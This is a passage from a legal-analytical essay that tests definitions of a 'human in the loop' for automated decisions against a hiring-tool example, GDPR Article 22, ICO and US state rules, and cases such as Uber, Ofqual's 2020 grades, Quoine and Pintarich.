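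A bigger difficulty is that the necessity condition counts too many people as in the loop. Baum and Laux give validating inputs as an example of an in-the-loop role. Read literally, their definition also includes the assistant who types in the paper application and the applicant who submitted it, because the tool cannot reject an application it never received. They don't discuss this. They could respond by describing the process as starting once the application is in the system, but then who is in the loop depends on how the process is described, as it did with the elevator. The ICO's line on data entry handles the problem more simply.

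People who are gates can also differ widely in how much they contribute. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) separates trivial monitoring, a single action at the endpoint and involved interaction. It would put a recruiter who clicks once at the end and one who works through the file with the tool in different groups, although both are gates for Baum and Laux.

### The veto nobody used

Baum and Laux's account differs most clearly from the definition that Crootof and colleagues use on the team leader's other 48 rejections. Under Baum and Laux's account, the team leader was in the loop for only two of the 50 rejections. Under the other definition, the team leader was in the loop for all 50, because the ability to intervene in an individual decision is enough.

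Crootof and colleagues may not be entirely consistent here. In a footnote on self-driving cars, they write that some cars that can drive themselves in all conditions will have no human in the loop, but that others may, for instance where the law gives people an incentive to use their option of taking control. If having that option were always enough to put a human in the loop, the incentive would not matter.

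Baum and Laux claim only that a supervisor who leaves a veto unused makes no causal difference to that particular output. They still see value in the unused veto. A supervisor who watches and deliberately lets a result stand has in effect certified it, since the supervisor would have vetoed a defective one. Baum and Laux think much of good oversight consists of this.

The timing test divides the 48 files differently again. Suppose the team leader opened 10 of them, read them and agreed with the rejections, but never opened the other 38. Reading a file and deciding to let the result stand is acting on the case, even though nothing changed. Somebody considered those 10 applicants when it could have helped them, which the other 38 could have had but didn't get. Both academic accounts treat all 48 alike, in opposite ways, and so miss the difference an applicant would care about most.

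This makes the test harder to apply, because a veto or a mandatory approval leaves a trace in the system, but a decision to do nothing looks the same as no review at all. A company that wants to count the 10 needs to record that the team leader opened the files and reached a view. The ICO's draft tells organisations to keep a record of how the human was involved.

### Spot checks, batches and late reviews

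Spot checks are easy to classify when each applicant's decision is considered separately. If a checker reads one in twenty rejections before they go out, the checker is a human in the loop only for those applicants. The check may still improve the tool for everyone, since an error in one file often points to the same error in others. If the checker finds that the tool misreads foreign diplomas and the company holds back every affected application for a person to read, those applicants also have a human in the loop. They don't have one if the company only corrects the software and runs it again, even though the tool is better.

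Batch review depends on what the reviewer does with the batch. Suppose that on Friday afternoon a recruiter reviews 200 of the tool's rejections from that week, before the company releases any. The review is in time for all 200, including those the tool scored on Monday. Baum and Laux call this synchronous supervision with latency, because their test is whether the person can intervene before the result takes effect, however long that takes.

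Their label doesn't quite fit their own definitions. If the company releases the rejections only after the recruiter has approved them, the approval is a mandatory sign-off, which makes the recruiter a gate. The recruiter is on the loop only if the batch goes out at five o'clock whether or not the recruiter has approved it. A lawyer assessing a real system should therefore find out whether decisions still go out when the reviewer is away.

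A person can also be in time to act on 200 cases without acting on each one. A recruiter who reads down a list of 200 names and presses "release all" has acted once, on the list. If the recruiter opened 30 of the files first, the other 170 applicants seem no better placed than people whom a spot check missed.

A review that happens after a decision takes effect fails the test, even if it is prompt and careful. Regulators applied the same principle in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), Uber's systems automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The deactivation could become permanent if the ratings stayed low. The case covered incidents between 2018 and 2022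 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL, which worked with the Dutch authority, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". Uber has appealed.

On timing, Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair: "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human."

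"First" matters because a driver loses income as soon as the account is deactivated. If a member of staff reads every such file within two days and restores the accounts of drivers who did nothing wrong, those drivers can work again but have still lost up to two days of fares. The suspension and any permanent closure need separate answers. Nobody took part in the suspension, but a human is in the loop for permanent closure if the same member of staff must approve it.

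The law may still require a human review after the decision, as Article 22(3) of the GDPR does by providing a right to human intervention. But that right applies only to automated decisions, so a company cannot cite the person who handles complaints as proof that the decision wasn't automated. The ICO's bank example supports the same conclusion.

### When a correction becomes training data

Many systems learn from the people who review their results, so one action can belong to two stages.

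In March, the recruiter overturns the tool's rejection of an applicant who had spent two years caring for a parent. On 1 April, the vendor retrains the model on the recruiter's approvals and corrections. In May, another carer applies, and the tool scores the application somewhat higher than it would have before, but still below the cut-off. The rejection goes out without anyone having read the application.

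The recruiter was a human in the loop for the March applicant but a trainer for the May applicant, like the labeller who marked the old applications, because the careful judgement made in March was about someone else. Baum and Laux would reach the same result, since they treat an intervention that triggers retraining as asynchronous supervision of later decisions. A vendor who advertises a model with ten thousand human corrections behind it is describing how people trained it, and a buyer can't tell from that number whether anyone will look at the next case.

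Training and use are harder to tell apart when a tool retrains quickly. Suppose a hiring tool updates itself after every correction. At ten o'clock a recruiter corrects one result, and a minute later the tool rescores 40 applicants who are still waiting. The correction changed some of those 40 outcomes before they took effect, but the recruiter acted on only one case. The recruiter becomes a human in the loop for the other 40 only by going on to look at them.

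A model that retrains on one recruiter's choices comes to imitate that recruiter, who will then tend to find its suggestions sensible, and dates and logs won't reveal this effect. A model can also shape a person's judgement. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care, and whose idea of what a dangerous patient looks like has gradually been shaped by the system's predictions. They call this hybrid intelligence, and contrast it with complementary intelligence, where the person could have formed the same judgement by independent means. Their example of complementary intelligence is a judge who weighs a reoffending score alongside the law and the facts of the case. A person in the loop or on it can make either kind of judgement, so neither the causal account nor the timing test establishes how independent the judgement was. Where the same person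 must both decide cases and oversee the tool, Baum and Laux recommend that someone structurally independent review the overall pattern of results.

### Eight people and one rejection

The hiring example can now include a few more people. The vendor's engineer and the labeller did their work last year. The company's HR manager sets the cut-off for each type of post and adjusts it monthly. An assistant typed in the Tuesday applicant's paper form on Friday, and the tool marked it for rejection on Sunday. The recruiter, who must approve every rejection before it goes out, read this file on Monday. A team leader can stop any approved rejection until nine on Tuesday, and a checker reads one in twenty of them before then. If an applicant complains, an appeal reviewer reads the file again.

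The decision in the table is the rejection of this one applicant, which took effect at nine on Tuesday.

| Person | What they did | In the loop under the 2023 definition? | Role in the causal account | Passes the timing test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Chose the features and a default cut-off | No | Designer | No |
| Labeller | Marked old applications as strong or weak | No | Outside it, as a trainer | No |
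| HR manager | Set the cut-off for this type of post | No | On the loop, anticipatory | No |
| Assistant | Typed in the form | Arguably | In the loop, read literally | No, because typing decides nothing |
| Recruiter | Read the file and approved the rejection | Yes | In the loop | Yes |
| Team leader | Could have stopped it, but never opened the file | Yes | On the loop, synchronous | No |
| Checker | Read other files, but not this one | Arguably | On the loop, synchronous | No |
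| Appeal reviewer | Read the file ten days later | No | In the loop of the appeal only | No for the rejection, yes for the appeal |

The answer in the HR manager's row would be less certain if the manager had changed the cut-off halfway through filling this post, as the lawyer changed the settings during a document search. Under the timing test, the answer would still be no, because the HR manager adjusted a number for a whole pool of applicants and read none of their forms. That answer would be hard to defend if only two applicants were left and the HR manager knew both of them.

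The team leader counts as a human in the loop because they could intervene, and the checker arguably counts for the same reason. The checker could have intervened in this file if they were free to pull out any file, but not if the software picked the sample and showed them nothing else.

All three approaches count the recruiter as a human in the loop, and their other differences hardly matter to the applicant as long as the recruiter does the job properly. Those differences would matter if the company dropped the approval step to save time. Seven people would still have worked on the system or the case. The team leader, whose veto went unused, would still be a human in the loop under the 2023 definition, but nobody would be under the timing test, and the rejection would be solely automated. The company would need the team leader or somebody else to open the file before nine o'clock to put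 a person back into the decision.

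## Dealing with rules that people fixed in advance

Suppose the company does drop the approval step, and the Tuesday applicant complains that a machine turned them down. The HR manager replies that no machine decided anything, because the manager decided in January to reject everyone who scored below 65 for this type of post, and the tool has carried out that decision ever since. If the manager is right, a test that looks only at use misses the human decision because it came too early.

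Rules fixed in advance are probably the hardest challenge to the definition, because people often speak as if whoever sets a rule has decided every case it covers. A café owner who puts up a "cards only" sign has already decided to refuse every banknote, and a till that refuses notes makes no further decision. The UK regulator has accepted a version of this argument.

### Payment cards and speed cameras

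The UK GDPR does not define "decision". In its draft guidance, the ICO defines it broadly as a conclusion or outcome that follows "consideration or analysis" and that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. But the system must also evaluate or analyse something about the person, and a system that only applies a rule someone has already set does not itself make a decision.

In the ICO's example, a business chooses in advance which payment cards to accept, and the ICO treats the decision as a human one when the system rejects a card. It contrasts this with a lettings platform that analyses someone's letting history, landlords' ratings and payment behaviour, then allows or blocks a lease. The lease decision is the system's because the system assesses the person.

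The same draft says that designing a system is not meaningful human involvement. The person who wrote the card rule therefore doesn't count as a human taking part, yet that person's role determines whether the system made a decision at all. Bygrave's programmer was in a similarly odd position, but both of Bygrave's answers preserved the affected person's right, whereas the ICO's answer removes it.

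EU authorities have used an example that looks much like the card and reached the opposite result. The Article 29 Working Party, the advisory body that the EDPB later replaced, wrote in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) that imposing speeding fines purely on camera evidence is automated decision-making. Yet people fix the speed limit in advance, and the system only applies it. Lawyers still rely on the example, which appears in Covington's *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025).

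The two examples can be partly reconciled. A shop that refuses a type of card refuses it from everyone, and the customer can usually pay another way. A speeding fine depends on finding that a particular car went too fast, and it requires someone to pay. The ICO lists fines, penalties and tax calculations among the outcomes with legal effect, and organisations often reach these by applying a fixed rule.

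The ICO's clocking-in example is also hard to reconcile with a broad reading of the card example. Flagging an employee after a set number of late arrivals is a very simple rule, yet the ICO locates the human involvement in the HR manager's review and doesn't mention whoever chose the number.

Requiring every decision to involve evaluation would also leave few automated decisions without profiling. The Article 29 Working Party explained profiling in terms of evaluating a person, and said that automated decisions can happen with or without it. In its example, a speeding fine would become a profiling decision if the authorities monitored someone's driving over time and set the amount according to, say, earlier offences. The ICO's definition also brings back something close to the Directive's condition about evaluating personal aspects, which the GDPR dropped.

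The Uber case points the same way as the speed camera. Somebody at Uber presumably chose how low a driver's ratings could fall, but the Dutch regulator still objected to a computer making such decisions "on its own", as Xinhua reported. (The ICO might well agree about Uber, since ratings evaluate a driver's work.)

The card example probably reaches the right result for the wrong reason. Rejecting a card rarely has a significant effect on anyone, which is enough to keep it outside the rules on automated decisions. An organisation would be unwise to rely on the example for a refusal that deprives someone of a benefit or a job.

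### From an income limit to a learned model

One way to find out how much of the outcome a rule's author decided is to ask whether the author, given the facts about a particular person, could have stated the outcome before the system ran.

Suppose a council gives grants towards heating bills, and a retired couple applies. They have an income of £18,000 a year, no children at home, no long-term illness and a well-insulated flat.

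Under the council's first rule, every household with an income below £20,000 gets a grant. The official who wrote the rule could look at the couple's file and say "yes" without using a computer.

The council then switches to a points system, with weights that the official chooses by hand. A household gets 2 points for every full £1,000 by which its income falls below £24,000, 3 for each child, 5 for a long-term illness and 4 for poor insulation. It needs 15 points to get a grant. The couple scores 12, so they get no grant. A family with an income of £23,500, two children, a parent with a long-term illness and poor insulation scores exactly 15 and gets a grant.

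The official could have worked out both results on paper in a minute, but that doesn't mean the official chose them. The official may never have compared a poor couple with a better-off family, and might be dismayed by the result.

Finally, the council fits a model to the records of 50,000 households to estimate the chance that a household will fall behind on its heating bill. The official sets a cut-off of 30%. The couple's estimate is 27%, so the system refuses them. The official could not have predicted this from the file without running the model. In March the council retrains the model on newer records, and the couple's estimate rises to 31%. They now qualify, although neither their circumstances nor the cut-off has changed.

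| Rule | What the official chose | Could the official state the couple's outcome from their file? | Outcome for the couple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income limit | The criterion and the limit | Yes, at a glance | Grant |
| Points | The criteria, weights and pass mark | Yes, with some arithmetic | Refusal |
| Learned model | What to predict and the cut-off | No, not without running the model | Refusal, then a grant after retraining |

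The HR manager's reply works best for a rule like the income limit. The hiring tool is a learned model, so choosing a cutoff of 65 does very little to determine who will score 64. The engineer's choices and the labeller's marks did more to determine the scores, but like the manager, neither of them could have predicted the Tuesday applicant's score.

The ICO's definition is fairly clear at the two ends of the scale, but not for the points. Adding up the points applies a rule that a human has already set, but it also evaluates personal information, so a council could argue it either way.

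Whoever writes a rule decides what happens to people who fit a description, but someone or something still has to find that a particular person fits it, and can get this wrong. A legislator who sets a speed limit, for example, never finds that a particular car was doing 58. The same is true of the income limit. Suppose the couple received a one-off back payment of £2,400, and the council's system counted it as regular income. The system would then record their income as £20,400 and refuse them, even though the official would have said, if asked, that back payments don't count.

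For that reason, the author of the rule is not a human in the loop anywhere on the scale. The author's ability to explain an outcome and answer for it varies along the scale. That ability matters a good deal for holding people responsible, but it doesn't put anyone in a position to notice the back payment.

Treating fixed rules as automated decisions has a drawback. The council would owe safeguards to thousands of people whom it refused correctly, and a reviewer with no power to waive the income limit could do little for most of them, though the reviewer could still correct errors such as the £20,400 figure. Exempting fixed rules, on the other hand, might push organisations towards cruder ones, though applicants can at least understand an income limit and see when the council has misapplied it.

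### England's exam grades in 2020

In a dispute over school exams, people did consider each student, but a formula fixed in advance turned their judgement into the outcome.

England cancelled its exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Ofqual (2020), the exams regulator, described the replacement in a privacy impact statement. Teachers estimated the grade each student would have got, then ranked the students in each subject. The exam boards ran these estimates and rankings through a standardisation model that Ofqual had designed.

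For each school and subject, the model started from the distribution of earlier students' grades (2017 to 2019 for most A levels). It moved this distribution up or down if the current students had done better or worse than their predecessors at an earlier stage of school. It then assigned the grades to students in the order of their teachers' ranking. Exam boards checked the results before issuing them. Schools with few candidates in a subject had different arrangements.

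Suppose a class has 20 students, and the model predicts two As, five Bs, eight Cs, four Ds and one E. The As and Bs go to the top seven students, so the student in eighth place gets a C, even if the teacher estimated a B and had good grounds for it.

Ofqual argued that Article 22 did not apply because the grades were not based solely on automated processing. It counted the teachers' grades and rankings as human intervention. Other staff at the school signed these off, and the model never changed the ranking order. Responsible officers at the exam boards also reviewed the outcomes and could reject them. Ofqual added that the model used no artificial intelligence and profiled the school rather than individual candidates.

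The ICO relayed Ofqual's position in a statement. *A-levels and data protection* (Information Rights and Wrongs, 2020) noted that this position seemed at odds with Ofqual's own acknowledgement that the process had "automated elements as well as human elements". A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons thought that the level of human intervention, including through appeals, could be decisive.

The teachers' role is the strongest part of Ofqual's case. They did much more than type in data, because they knew the student and made a judgement about that student before the grade took effect. The judgement also made a difference, since a student who got a C when ranked eighth would have got a B if ranked seventh. But the teacher who ranked the student eighth did not choose the C. Ofqual planned to publish the final details of the model only on results day, so the teacher could not have worked out where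 the Bs would stop.

Each grade can be traced back to the teachers' ranking of students and the model's calculation of how many of each grade there would be. A student who objected to being ranked eighth was disputing a human decision, while one who accepted that rank but thought it deserved a B was objecting to the use of the school's past results, which no teacher could alter for that student.

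The exam board officers could change a result, but according to Ofqual they mostly reviewed whole subjects and, where appropriate, particular schools. Staff also looked into results that seemed anomalous. An officer who considered an individual student's result was in the loop for that student. For most students, the sign-off looks more like a recruiter pressing "release all". The appeals came after the grades, so they are not evidence that a human made the original decision.

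On this analysis, Ofqual's argument fails for many of the students whose grades the model lowered, although a court might have given the rankings more weight. No court decided the point. According to Blake Morgan's *Big data and algorithms* (2020), students had begun legal challenges, and many commentators had disputed Ofqual's view, before the governments changed course. IAPP (2020), a privacy professionals' association, reported that Ofqual had conceded that students would broadly receive the grades their schools had estimated. IAPP's *A forgotten right gets into action in UK A-level controversy* explains that the exam boards would have had to take new decisions if the original grades had been solely automated.

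### What the programmer knew

Courts have sometimes had good reason to focus on the person who wrote the program rather than on anyone involved in its use. The HR manager might cite a cryptocurrency case from Singapore.

Quoine ran an exchange where people traded bitcoin and ether. In April 2017 it changed some passwords and by oversight did not update the program that supplied most of the exchange's buy and sell offers. The program lost access to outside prices, and the number of offers fell. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price.

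B2C2, a trading company, was the seller. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed its software to use a price of 10 bitcoin for one ether if there were too few orders to calculate one from. Thirteen trades went through at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled them the next day, and B2C2 sued.

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Quoine argued before the Singapore Court of Appeal that the contracts were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake. That argument depended on what B2C2 had known about the mistake, but nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over. Four of the five judges therefore asked whether Boonen, when he wrote the program, knew or ought to have known that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the price, and whether he meant to exploit that. They found that he had mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2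 if something unexpected happened, and Quoine lost on this point.

The judges relied on the program being deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input and only does what the programmer set it to do. A learned model that nobody is retraining also gives the same output for the same input. But its programmer may not know what it will do with a particular input, so the ruling doesn't transfer easily to the hiring tool. The trial judge had already expected the law to develop for computers that could be said to have minds of their own.

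The majority also considered what Boonen knew from the time he wrote the code until the contract was formed. If he had learned of the buyers' mistake during that period and left the program running to profit from it, that knowledge would have counted.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades. The answer seemed obvious to him, because Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and in effect he imagined a human in the loop. The majority refused to do so, because the parties had chosen to trade by algorithm and had not bargained for a final chance to review the terms.

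None of this makes Boonen a human in the loop. The Singapore Court of Appeal described such contracts as concluded without direct human involvement, apart from the creation of the algorithms. It considered the programmer's knowledge because nobody else's was available. Unlike B2C2 and the other traders, job applicants did not choose to deal with an algorithm, and Article 22 protects them without their having to bargain for it.

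### The letter that the tax officer had not read

An Australian court had to decide whether a letter from the tax office amounted to a decision. Joseph Pintarich owed the office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked it to cancel the interest. In December 2014 an officer typed some details into a template for bulk letters and sent the resulting letter without reading it. The letter said that the office would accept A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" an estimated amount of interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed money from a bank and paid on time.

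The tax office later refused to cancel most of the interest. Pintarich argued that it had already agreed to do so and could not decide again. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges thought the natural reading of the letter favoured him, but he lost by two to one. The majority held that a decision to cancel interest needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The officer had agreed to give Pintarich time to pay, but had reached no conclusion about the interest.

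Duncan Kerr dissented. He would have judged the matter by its circumstances and by how the letter would look to the outside world. The officer had authority to decide, had been dealing with this request, and had sent a letter that anyone would take for a decision. Kerr thought the expectation that a decision involves human mental processes was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", and pointed to an Australian statute on business names that already lets computer programs make an agency's decisions.

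AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) traces the majority's two elements to an earlier immigration case. The High Court refused to hear an appeal from Pintarich. According to Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich*, the tax office has since said that the ruling follows existing authority.

Applying the majority's test to Article 22 would be absurd. A system that refuses a loan with nobody watching goes through no mental process, so under the test it would make no decision, and the right against solely automated decisions would protect nobody. The majority did not support such a use. It accepted that its general statement might not fit every issue and called the facts quite unusual.

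The ruling does help show a narrower point, that one person can be a human in the loop for one sentence of a letter and not for another. The officer worked on Pintarich's case before the letter went out, and was in the loop for the extra time to pay. But the officer gave no thought to the interest in the case, and the template supplied that wording.

Neither court's approach helps the HR manager much. If the Tuesday applicant claims that the company set the cut-off at 65 to keep out people who had taken time off to care for relatives, the *Quoine* approach makes sense, and what the HR manager knew and wanted in January matters. If the employer were a public body and a statute let only one official reject candidates, a judge might ask, as in *Pintarich*, whether that official ever reached a conclusion about this candidate. Under Article 22, the company has to name somebody who considered the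 application before nine o'clock on Tuesday, and the decision in January doesn't make the HR manager that person.

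## Judging whether the person's involvement is real

Suppose the company names the recruiter as the person who considered the Tuesday applicant. The tool's log shows that the recruiter opened the file at 16:52 on Monday and approved the rejection eleven seconds later, between two other rejections that took about as long. The recruiter acted on this application and did so in time, but it is hard to believe that anything in the file could have changed the result.

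A person can be present while a system is in use and still be unable to affect the outcome. The software might give a recruiter only an "approve" button. The company might reprimand recruiters who disagree with the tool too often, or give each of them 600 files a day, which leaves 48 seconds per file in an eight-hour shift. Legal scholars mostly accept that the ability to affect the outcome matters, but disagree about whether it belongs in the definition of a human in the loop.

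### Whether a rubber stamp is in the loop

Crootof and colleagues define a human in the loop without requiring the person's involvement to be effective. Their definition covers people who are unable to achieve what the regulator wanted from them, including people who merely rubber-stamp a result. They chose this definition deliberately because they wanted to study laws that put people into automated processes without making sure those people can do the job, and requiring effectiveness would have excluded those cases.

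Crootof and colleagues give the example of a Tesla driver. The US road safety regulator found sixteen cases in which the car's Autopilot software gave up control less than a second before a crash, which left the driver too little time to do much. Crootof and colleagues argue that liability rules may encourage manufacturers to hand over control this way, because the driver is then more likely to be blamed. Under their definition, the driver is a human in the loop whom the law has put in a bad position. Under a stricter definition, the driver would not be in the loop at all, so a rule written to protect humans in the loop would not cover the driver, who most needed that protection.

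Two of the three authors had earlier taken a stricter view. Kaminski argued in 2019 that human involvement must be meaningful for a decision to fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR. If that is right, Article 22 also restricts some decisions that have a human in the loop in the 2023 sense. Crootof argued in 2015 that a weapon with only nominal human involvement should count as "effectively autonomous". In *Strange Loops*, a 2019 article about the gap between apparent and actual human involvement, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser require "some degree of meaningful influence". Ben Green's position seems to lie in between. As Crootof and colleagues read it, the person needs discretion to use or reject the algorithm's output, but not necessarily a meaningful capacity to do so.

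One clear advantage of the stricter definition is that a company with only the eleven-second recruiter could not truthfully say it had a human in the loop. A law requiring a human in the loop would also be harder to satisfy with a token person.

Requiring the person's involvement to be effective also has drawbacks. Nobody could tell from a description of the process who was in the loop, and the answer might change during the week as the recruiter got tired. "Effective" also depends on what the person is there to do. Crootof and colleagues list nine kinds of role, including correcting errors, protecting people's dignity, taking responsibility and adding "friction" to a process. Someone whose job is to slow down a hasty process may do it well without changing any results.

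It seems better to separate being a human in the loop from being meaningfully involved. The recruiter is a human in the loop, and a lawyer can then ask whether the recruiter's involvement was meaningful. A legislature can choose whichever test suits its purpose, and the UK uses both in section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025). For most organisations, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement. For the intelligence services, a decision is "entirely" automated only if the process lacks an "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An intelligence officer who approved a result in eleven seconds would have had that opportunity, regardless of how they used it.

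### What the legal tests require

The GDPR does not explain how much human involvement is enough, but the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines do. They state that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". A decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies the machine's profiles to people but has no actual influence on the result. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

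Under the UK statute, anyone judging whether human involvement is "meaningful" must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that human involvement is or is not meaningful in particular kinds of case. A future government could therefore decide whether the eleven-second approval counts as meaningful.

The ICO's draft guidance currently gives five criteria. The person should review the decision at a point where the review can have an actual impact, be able to influence the outcome, and have the discretion and authority to change it. They should also have suitable training and qualifications, and take into account the data and factors behind the decision. The ICO says the list is not exhaustive and expects reviewers to apply it every time they make a decision about someone.

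California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, uses human involvement to decide which technology its rules cover. The rules apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, quotes the three things a reviewer must do or have, which appear in the table below. An earlier draft also covered technology whose output was "a key factor" in a human's decision. Under that draft, the rules would have applied if a recruiter gave the score a lot of weight, even if they read every file carefully. Faegre Drinker reports that the regulator narrowed the definition after broad criticism. The compliance date is 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

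Colorado's facial recognition law, which applies to state and local agencies, sets two tests for human reviewers. Agencies must subject decisions with legal or similarly significant effects to "meaningful human review", according to the legislature's summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Facial Recognition*. The definition, reproduced in Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 24-18-301*, requires review or oversight by one or more people who have the prescribed training and the authority to alter the decision. According to FindLaw's *Use of facial recognition service*, that training must cover what the system can and cannot do, and how to interpret its output and act on it.

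The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) contains a fuller definition. The bill covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

| | EU guidelines | UK draft guidance | California | Colorado, facial recognition | Colorado, 2026 act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | "authority and competence to change the decision" | "discretion and authority to alter the decision" | "authority to make or change the decision" | "authority to alter a decision under review" | "authority to approve, modify, or override" the decision |
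| Knowledge | Competence | Training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Must "know how to interpret and use the technology's output" | Prescribed training | Training, plus information on the output's intended use, limitations, inputs and principal factors |
| Material to consider | "all the relevant data" | "relevant data and factors on which the decision was based" | The output and any other relevant information | Not specified | "relevant, available primary evidence" |
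| Effect on the result | More than applying profiles "without any actual influence on the result" | "actual impact on the outcome" | Not specified | Not specified | Reviewer "does not default to the system output" |

All five tests require authority, which is the easiest element for a company to supply because the company can write it into a job description. If Colorado's facial recognition test applied to hiring, a trained recruiter with a working "override" button might well pass it in eleven seconds, because the definition accepts "oversight" without requiring the recruiter to look at anything in particular.

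The row on material matters most to the Tuesday applicant, who left work for two years to care for a parent. Suppose the tool uses dates of employment and ignores the covering letter, which explains the gap. Read literally, the ICO's draft lets the recruiter look only at the dates, because the decision was based on them. California's wording would also cover the letter, as would Colorado's 2026 wording, since a covering letter, unlike a score, is presumably primary evidence. The ICO may not have intended its wording to be narrower, and could fix it in the final guidance by adding a few words.

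"Actual influence" is awkward too. A recruiter who reads 100 files carefully and agrees with the tool about all of them has changed no results. A sensible reading is that the recruiter had influence if they would have changed a result when the file warranted it. Colorado's phrase about not defaulting to the output expresses this better, though it is harder to prove, because it describes how the reviewer works rather than how often they disagree with the tool.

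All these tests give a yes or no answer, but a legislature can instead define levels of human involvement. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* points out that the older Colorado Privacy Act distinguishes solely automated processing from "human reviewed" and "human involved" processing, and governs all three. A company then has less to gain from adding a token reviewer, because its processing would still be regulated under another category.

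### When the tool is usually right

Veale, Binns and Van Kleek (2018) raise a more basic difficulty in *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning*. If people expect a system to outperform humans, it is unclear what the human reviewer should do, because routine disagreement would be arbitrary at best and harmful at worst. They conclude that the EU guidelines imply that such systems must always count as solely automated.

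Suppose a recruiter and a tool each judge 100 applications, and each application should lead to either an interview or a rejection. The tool gets 95 right, and the recruiter, working alone, gets 80. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree about 23 applications, and the tool will be right about 19 of those. A recruiter who always followed their own view would correct 4 of the tool's mistakes and introduce 19 new ones.

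But such systems are not always solely automated, because the recruiter may be able to see things that the tool cannot. Suppose two of the tool's five mistakes happened because it misread dates that are plain to anyone who opens the form. A recruiter who overrides the tool only in those cases raises the number of right answers from 95 to 97. Although the recruiter agreed with the tool 98% of the time, this involvement is real and helped two people. Veale and colleagues themselves recommend designing systems in which people can add something to the machine's results.

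The careful recruiter would have much the same figures as a colleague who approves everything unread, so a low override rate alone is weak evidence of whether the involvement is real. An assessor also has to look at the conditions in which the person works. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), gives a useful checklist that builds on the EU guidelines and adds independence, resources and time.

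The AEPD illustrates the need for authority with a prison officer who handles an inmate's request for parole. An algorithm predicts the inmate's risk of reoffending and a judge decides. The officer can change neither the prediction nor the decision, so the officer's involvement does not count. On independence, the AEPD warns about employers who limit how many results a reviewer may dispute, or who make it disadvantageous for the reviewer to dispute them. A large investment in a system can also discourage staff from questioning it.

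Its example about time is a reviewer who must check 100 reports of 100 pages every day, which would mean reading and analysing 21 pages a minute. That reviewer could have full authority and excellent training, and could nominally pass most of the tests in the table.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* recounts an extreme case, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. The operator in the driver's seat could take over at any moment. The car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but gave its first warning only 0.2 seconds before, roughly the time a person takes to react. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The late warning was not the whole problem, since the operator had allegedly been watching a phone, but the operator bore all the criminal liability and the company bore none.

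### Counting the questions that matter

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* tries to define influence precisely using the theory of computation. It starts from an oracle machine, a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source called the oracle, and continue with the answer. The program can use the answer regardless of how the oracle found it. Mathematicians write the combination as T^f, where T is the program and f is the oracle. The same program may produce different results with a different oracle.

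Suppose the oracle can determine whether any given number is prime. To find out whether n + 1 is prime, a program can add one to n, query the oracle once and return the answer unchanged. This is a many-one reduction. To count the primes up to n, a program can query the oracle about each number in turn and add up the yeses. This is a Turing reduction, in which the program may make many queries, choose each one based on earlier answers, and keep computing after the last. The number of queries here grows with n, so no fixed limit works for every n.

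In a hiring process, T is everything the company has set up, including the software and the rules for when to consult someone, and f is the recruiter's judgement. A query to the recruiter is "real" only if different answers change how the process continues and more than one final output is still possible. If the tool asks the recruiter to rate an applicant's letter but then rejects everyone below the cut-off whatever the rating, the query is not real.

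The account then has three grades:

- In trivial monitoring, the process consults a person but asks no real queries. The person can stop the process, which then produces no output. If they let it run, the result is the same whoever is watching. An example is a route planner that offers a driver one route to take or ignore.
- In an endpoint action, the process asks one real query at the end, and the person's answer is the output. The planner might offer the fastest route and the most fuel-efficient one, and the driver chooses.
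- In involved interaction, the process asks more than one real query, possibly with no limit set in advance. A driver who wants to visit a sibling might answer questions about dates and luggage, and end up with advice to take the train.

The hiring tool could work in any of these ways. A recruiter who can only halt the rejection emails is a trivial monitor. A recruiter who receives a score and chooses between an interview, a reserve list and rejection performs an endpoint action. The recruiter has an involved interaction with the tool if it prompts the recruiter to decide whether eight months of unpaid work should count as experience, recalculates, and then requests input on something else that the answer has made important.

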